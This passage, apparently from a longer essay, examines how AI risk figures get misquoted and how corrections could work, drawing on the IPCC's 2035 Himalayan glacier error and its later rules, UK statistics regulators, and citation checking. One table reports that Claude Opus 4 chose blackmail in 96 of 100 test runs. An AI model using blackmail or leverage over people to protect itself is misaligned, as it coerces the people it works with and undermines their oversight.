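How far a figure can be traced also depends on what kind of number it is. A figure from the 2022 survey can be traced to the anonymised answers, and the blackmail rate to the original chart and code, but a personal estimate can be traced only to the speaker's own words.

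## Which rules for publishing and correcting figures would transfer?

Finding the mistake in Tegmark's sentence doesn't oblige TIME to correct it. A few institutions have rules for the people who publish or repeat figures. The best-documented rules belong to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, which revised them after publishing a false date.

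### Glaciers gone by 2035

In 2007 the IPCC reported a "very high" likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 or sooner if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence of the report contradicted this, projecting that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

In *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) traced both sentences and found that the first came from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF. WWF had relied on a 1999 news story in *New Scientist*, which in turn relied on an unpublished study by the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. That study gives no date for the glaciers' disappearance.

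People still disagree about who supplied the date. In *I wrote the offending article. I stand by it*, Pearce (2010) says that Hasnain gave him 2035 as the conclusion of the unpublished report. Hasnain denied putting forward such a date. He told The Christian Science Monitor that he had noticed the mistake ten years earlier but had not asked for a correction because it wasn't in a scientific journal.

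The second sentence probably has a different origin. A 1996 paper predicted the same shrinkage, from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, for all the world's glaciers and ice caps by 2350. Someone apparently copied 2350 as 2035 and applied the areas to the Himalayas, whose glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres. A reviewer who looked up the Himalayan glacier area could have rejected the sentence without knowing its source, as Singer did with the theft estimate. The 2035 date also fails a simple check, because it would have required the glaciers to shrink 25 times as fast after 1999 as they had between 1960 and 1999.

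The IPCC had an elaborate review process and kept the comments. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by a body representing national science academies, reports that six experts read the section in the first draft and none criticised it. On the second draft, one reviewer wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The section's authors noted that they had "missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer pointed to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalayas were growing. The authors replied that they could not get the papers.

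The Indian government objected to a similar passage in the draft summary for policymakers and asked for a reference or its deletion. The authors deleted it, but the claim stayed in the chapter and the technical summary.

### The withdrawal

In January 2010 the Sunday Times reported where the date had come from. On January 18, according to Hood (2010), the IPCC promised to investigate, and an expert said he had warned of the mistake. Two days later the IPCC (2010) issued a statement regretting the "poorly substantiated estimates" in one paragraph of a 938-page volume. It stood by its broader conclusion that glaciers would lose mass faster during the century.

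The statement never mentions 2035, so someone who searched for the false date would not find it there. It also gives no better estimate for writers to use instead.

Polls in the United States and Britain showed falling confidence in climate science around this time. The glacier error can't explain the whole decline, since someone had also just leaked climate scientists' emails. Still, the polls are better evidence than Doss or Green had that an inaccurate number can damage a cause's credibility.

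### What the IPCC changed

The UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review of the IPCC's process. The review took about four months and cost up to $950,000. The council's twelve-member committee concluded that the process was sound overall and that the rules on unreviewed sources were adequate, but that authors did not always follow those rules. It recommended enforcing the rules more strictly, listing unacceptable sources and flagging every unreviewed source.

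The IPCC (2011) adopted revised procedures in Kampala. Under the version it keeps online (IPCC, 2018), authors may not rely on blogs, social media, broadcasts or personal communications, and newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources. Reports by governments, companies and other organisations remain acceptable if authors check their quality. Authors do not have to flag these reports, and all sources go into one reference list.

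The new ban on citing magazines would not have stopped the glacier error by itself, because the IPCC cited WWF's report rather than the magazine behind it. The duty to check each source could have stopped it, and the IPCC already had that rule in 2007 and quoted it in its apology.

The ban would exclude most personal estimates of AI risk, since Hubinger gave his on X and Amodei gave his on stage. That would be sensible in a chapter on how likely extinction is, but wrong in one on what AI researchers believe, where Hubinger's post is the best evidence available.

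The IPCC also adopted a procedure for handling errors in May 2011. Anyone can report an error to its secretariat, which logs the report and sends it to the leaders of the group responsible. If those leaders and the chapter's authors agree that there is a mistake, they write a correction, with outside experts if they need them. If they can't agree on its wording, a committee of at least three outsiders proposes one. If that fails too, the IPCC posts a "contested erratum", which describes the alleged error and explains that the dispute is unresolved. The IPCC's *Errata* page lists every correction.

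According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), the procedure covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had. It would not apply to the 2061 forecast of human-level AI, which is outdated rather than mistaken.

### Rules for stating a probability

The InterAcademy Council also criticised how IPCC authors expressed certainty. One group had given "very high confidence", defined as at least a 9 in 10 chance of being right, to the statement that nearly all European regions would suffer from "some future impacts of climate change". A claim that vague could hardly turn out false, so the high confidence meant little. The committee advised authors to give probabilities only when the outcome was well defined and they had enough evidence, and to explain how they had arrived at them. Amodei's 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" does not refer to a well-defined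 outcome.

New guidance followed within months. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. Confidence is a judgement in words, from "very low" to "very high", based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Likelihood is a probability, so "likely" means at least 66 percent and "very unlikely" means at most 10 percent. Authors also have to explain in the chapter what each key finding is based on, in a "traceable account".

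Several of the detailed rules apply directly to p(doom):

- If a process is poorly understood, authors give neither a probability nor a level of confidence. They describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high.
- "About as likely as not" must not stand for "we don't know". Someone who answers 50 percent because they have no idea breaks this rule.
- If an outcome depends on an earlier event, authors assess the two separately. Irving's 50 percent, for example, assumes that someone builds a superintelligence.
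- Each author should write down an estimate before the group discusses it, the same remedy that Hinton's two answers suggest.

Under the first rule, the risk of extinction from AI would probably get a rating of "limited evidence, low agreement" and no number. AI researchers' opinions about the risk could still get a number, because AI Impacts measured them.

Such rules don't ensure that people follow them. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors had applied the scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales remained unclear. The IPCC had not updated the guidance since 2010.

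The closest equivalent in AI is the International AI Safety Report. About 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write it for governments. The second edition, published in February 2026, follows the first in describing in words how experts disagree about losing control of AI, without giving a probability of its own. The 2025 edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. It also put an asterisk beside references from AI companies, much like the flag that the InterAcademy Council wanted.

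This follows the IPCC's approach to poorly understood questions, and it leaves no official estimate for anyone to misquote. But "modest" could mean 1 percent to one reader and 20 percent to another, and journalists who want a number will take one from a list of p(doom)s. Bengio's team could give them a sound number by printing the ESPAI range of 38 to 51 percent of respondents, along with the survey question and date, and labelling it as a measure of opinion.

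### A regulator of ministers' numbers

Britain has an official body that objects when politicians misuse statistics. The UK Statistics Authority was created under a 2007 act, as Chote (2025), then its chair, told a parliamentary committee. Its regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, checks official statistics against a code of practice and considers complaints about how people use them in public debate. Its main tool is a published letter, and it can't fine a minister or make one retract a claim.

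A letter from May 2026 shows how this works. Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the opposition, had told parliament that 1.5 million more people were out of work and claiming Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, than when the prime minister took office. A week later, *Letter from Penny Young to Kemi Badenoch MP* (Young, 2026) confirmed the number, putting the increase at 1.46 million. But about 1.1 million of those people were already out of work and had only moved from older benefits, under a transfer that began before the government took office. That leaves about 360,000, or a quarter of the figure.

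Young, the Authority's interim chair, asked Badenoch to "be mindful of providing relevant context" in future and imposed no penalty. The letter is a good model for AI figures because it deals with a correct number that misleads when quoted without its conditions.

The Authority also rebukes ministers. According to Today in the Markets' *UK statistics chief criticises ministers for misleading tax claims*, Chote criticised a Treasury minister for claiming that taxes for the average worker had fallen by £1,000. It was Chote's third such intervention in three months.

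Sometimes a rebuke has little effect. Before the 2016 referendum on European Union membership, the Authority's chair, Andrew Dilnot, said it was misleading for the Leave campaign to claim that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week. The figure ignored Britain's rebate, which was deducted before Britain sent any money. The campaign kept using the figure. In September 2017 Dilnot's successor wrote to Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, to object that he had repeated it. Johnson rejected the criticism.

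The Office does not seem to have ruled on an AI risk figure. Its closest case concerned the chancellor's claims about the British technology sector. In reply to a complaint, Humpherson (2024), the Office's head, reported that a public relations agency had produced the press release behind the claims, working with an industry council and the data company Dealroom. In February 2026 the Office also wrote to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry about how the inquiry had presented modelling, so its interest extends to modelled figures. The Office's *Innovation and regulatory evolution* discusses AI as a tool for producing official statistics.

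Two limits on the Office for Statistics Regulation's work matter more for AI than its lack of penalties. According to its *Annual Review of Casework 2024/25* (2025), the office doesn't generally comment on how the media use statistics, which it leaves to separate regulators, so it would ignore most retellings of the ESPAI claim. It also has no authority over American company heads.

Ministers are more likely to quote figures about AI's benefits than figures about its risks. Parker writes in *Measuring up* that estimates of potential savings informed the British government's 2025 decision to spend more on AI in public services. Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* that the Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body where Parker works, found recurring weaknesses in the evidence for such claims. An inflated estimate of savings can distort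 decisions about AI risk, even if it doesn't mention risk, by making caution look too expensive. The Office could act if a minister cited such an estimate.

### Why journals rarely check quotations

Unlike the Office, journals can refuse to publish a paper until its author fixes a mistake. Yet quotations in medicine have not become more accurate, and Baethge and Jergas call for better editorial processes.

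One reason reviewers don't check every quotation is the time it takes. In the studies covered by the review, authors quoted each reference 1.56 times on average, so a paper with 40 references contains about 62 quotations. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take more than ten hours, and most reviewers are unpaid. Checking also takes judgement, so an author may dispute the result. Reviewers mostly assess a paper's own argument, and even the IPCC's reviewers did not trace the glacier date back to its source.

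A journal could instead check ten quotations at random in each accepted paper, which would take under two hours. If 8 percent of quotations contain serious errors, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 57 percent

Editors could then ask authors who failed the check to recheck the rest. The same method would work for a newsletter or think tank that publishes AI risk figures, but only if an editor reads the text before publication, which doesn't happen with posts on X.

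### What AI risk figures lack

All these remedies need someone who can correct the number, someone with the standing to object when others misuse it, and a lasting place to publish the correction.

| | Survey result | Personal estimate | Test rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can correct the number? | The survey team | Only the speaker | The company or testing group |
| Who can object with authority? | The UK regulator, if a British minister quotes it | The same | The same |
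| Where does a correction go? | The survey's own page | Often only a later post or interview | The results page, as at METR |

Survey teams and testers could adopt something like the IPCC's error procedure now. AI Impacts already answers its critics in public, but an outsider should decide disputed cases because a team has an interest in how complaints about its own survey are resolved. A "contested erratum" would suit the dispute over nonresponse to the survey, which nobody can yet settle.

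The largest gap is in the second row, because no body has the job of objecting when a columnist or podcast guest garbles an AI figure. A learned society could do this job. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) shows that British statisticians want to help measure AI's reliability and risks. The society couldn't compel anyone either, but an editor would find a letter from it harder to dismiss than one from AI Impacts, which would be defending its own work.

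### A sentence ready to quote

The producer of a figure can act without waiting for any of this. Writers will shorten a finding anyway, so the producer can publish a short version that keeps the population, question, outcome and date.

| Figure | A sentence to quote | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 survey | At least half of 162 machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a 10 percent or higher chance that failure to control AI will cause human extinction or similarly lasting disempowerment. | "Over 700" researchers; extinction alone |
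| Blackmail test | In 100 runs of an invented scenario that closed off milder options, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 96 times, Anthropic reported in June 2025. | "96% of tested scenarios" |
| Hubinger's estimate | In September 2026 Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans by September 2036 at more than 10 percent. | "By 2030" |

None of the sentences is longer than 30 words. The sentence for Hubinger gives a calendar date, which is harder to merge with Coxon's deadline than "within the next decade" was. Only Hubinger can confirm that by "could kill" he meant "kills", which is a good reason for speakers to write their own sentences. Only Amodei can write the sentence for his figure, because he has not defined his outcome.

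Gelles's abstract and Grace's announcement both separated the number from its conditions. If the conditions are in the same sentence as the number, preferably before it, a writer quoting the number has to delete them deliberately. For a survey, the sentence could also follow the IPCC's advice to state a chance both ways. The median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of the 162 researchers gave 10 percent or more, and at least half gave 10 percent or less.

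No one seems to have tested whether ready-made sentences reduce misquotation. A research group could do so by sending a press release to a list of journalists, including the sentence in only half the copies, and comparing the resulting articles. The sentence won't stop a writer who wants a more dramatic or milder claim, but an editor can check the claim against it.

A correction should be as easy to find as the original figure. A producer can keep both on the same page and print the wrong version beside the right one, as in "The figure is 96 of 100 runs of one scenario, not 96 percent of scenarios." Someone who searches for the false claim will then find the correction. The IPCC's statement on the glaciers made this difficult by leaving out 2035.
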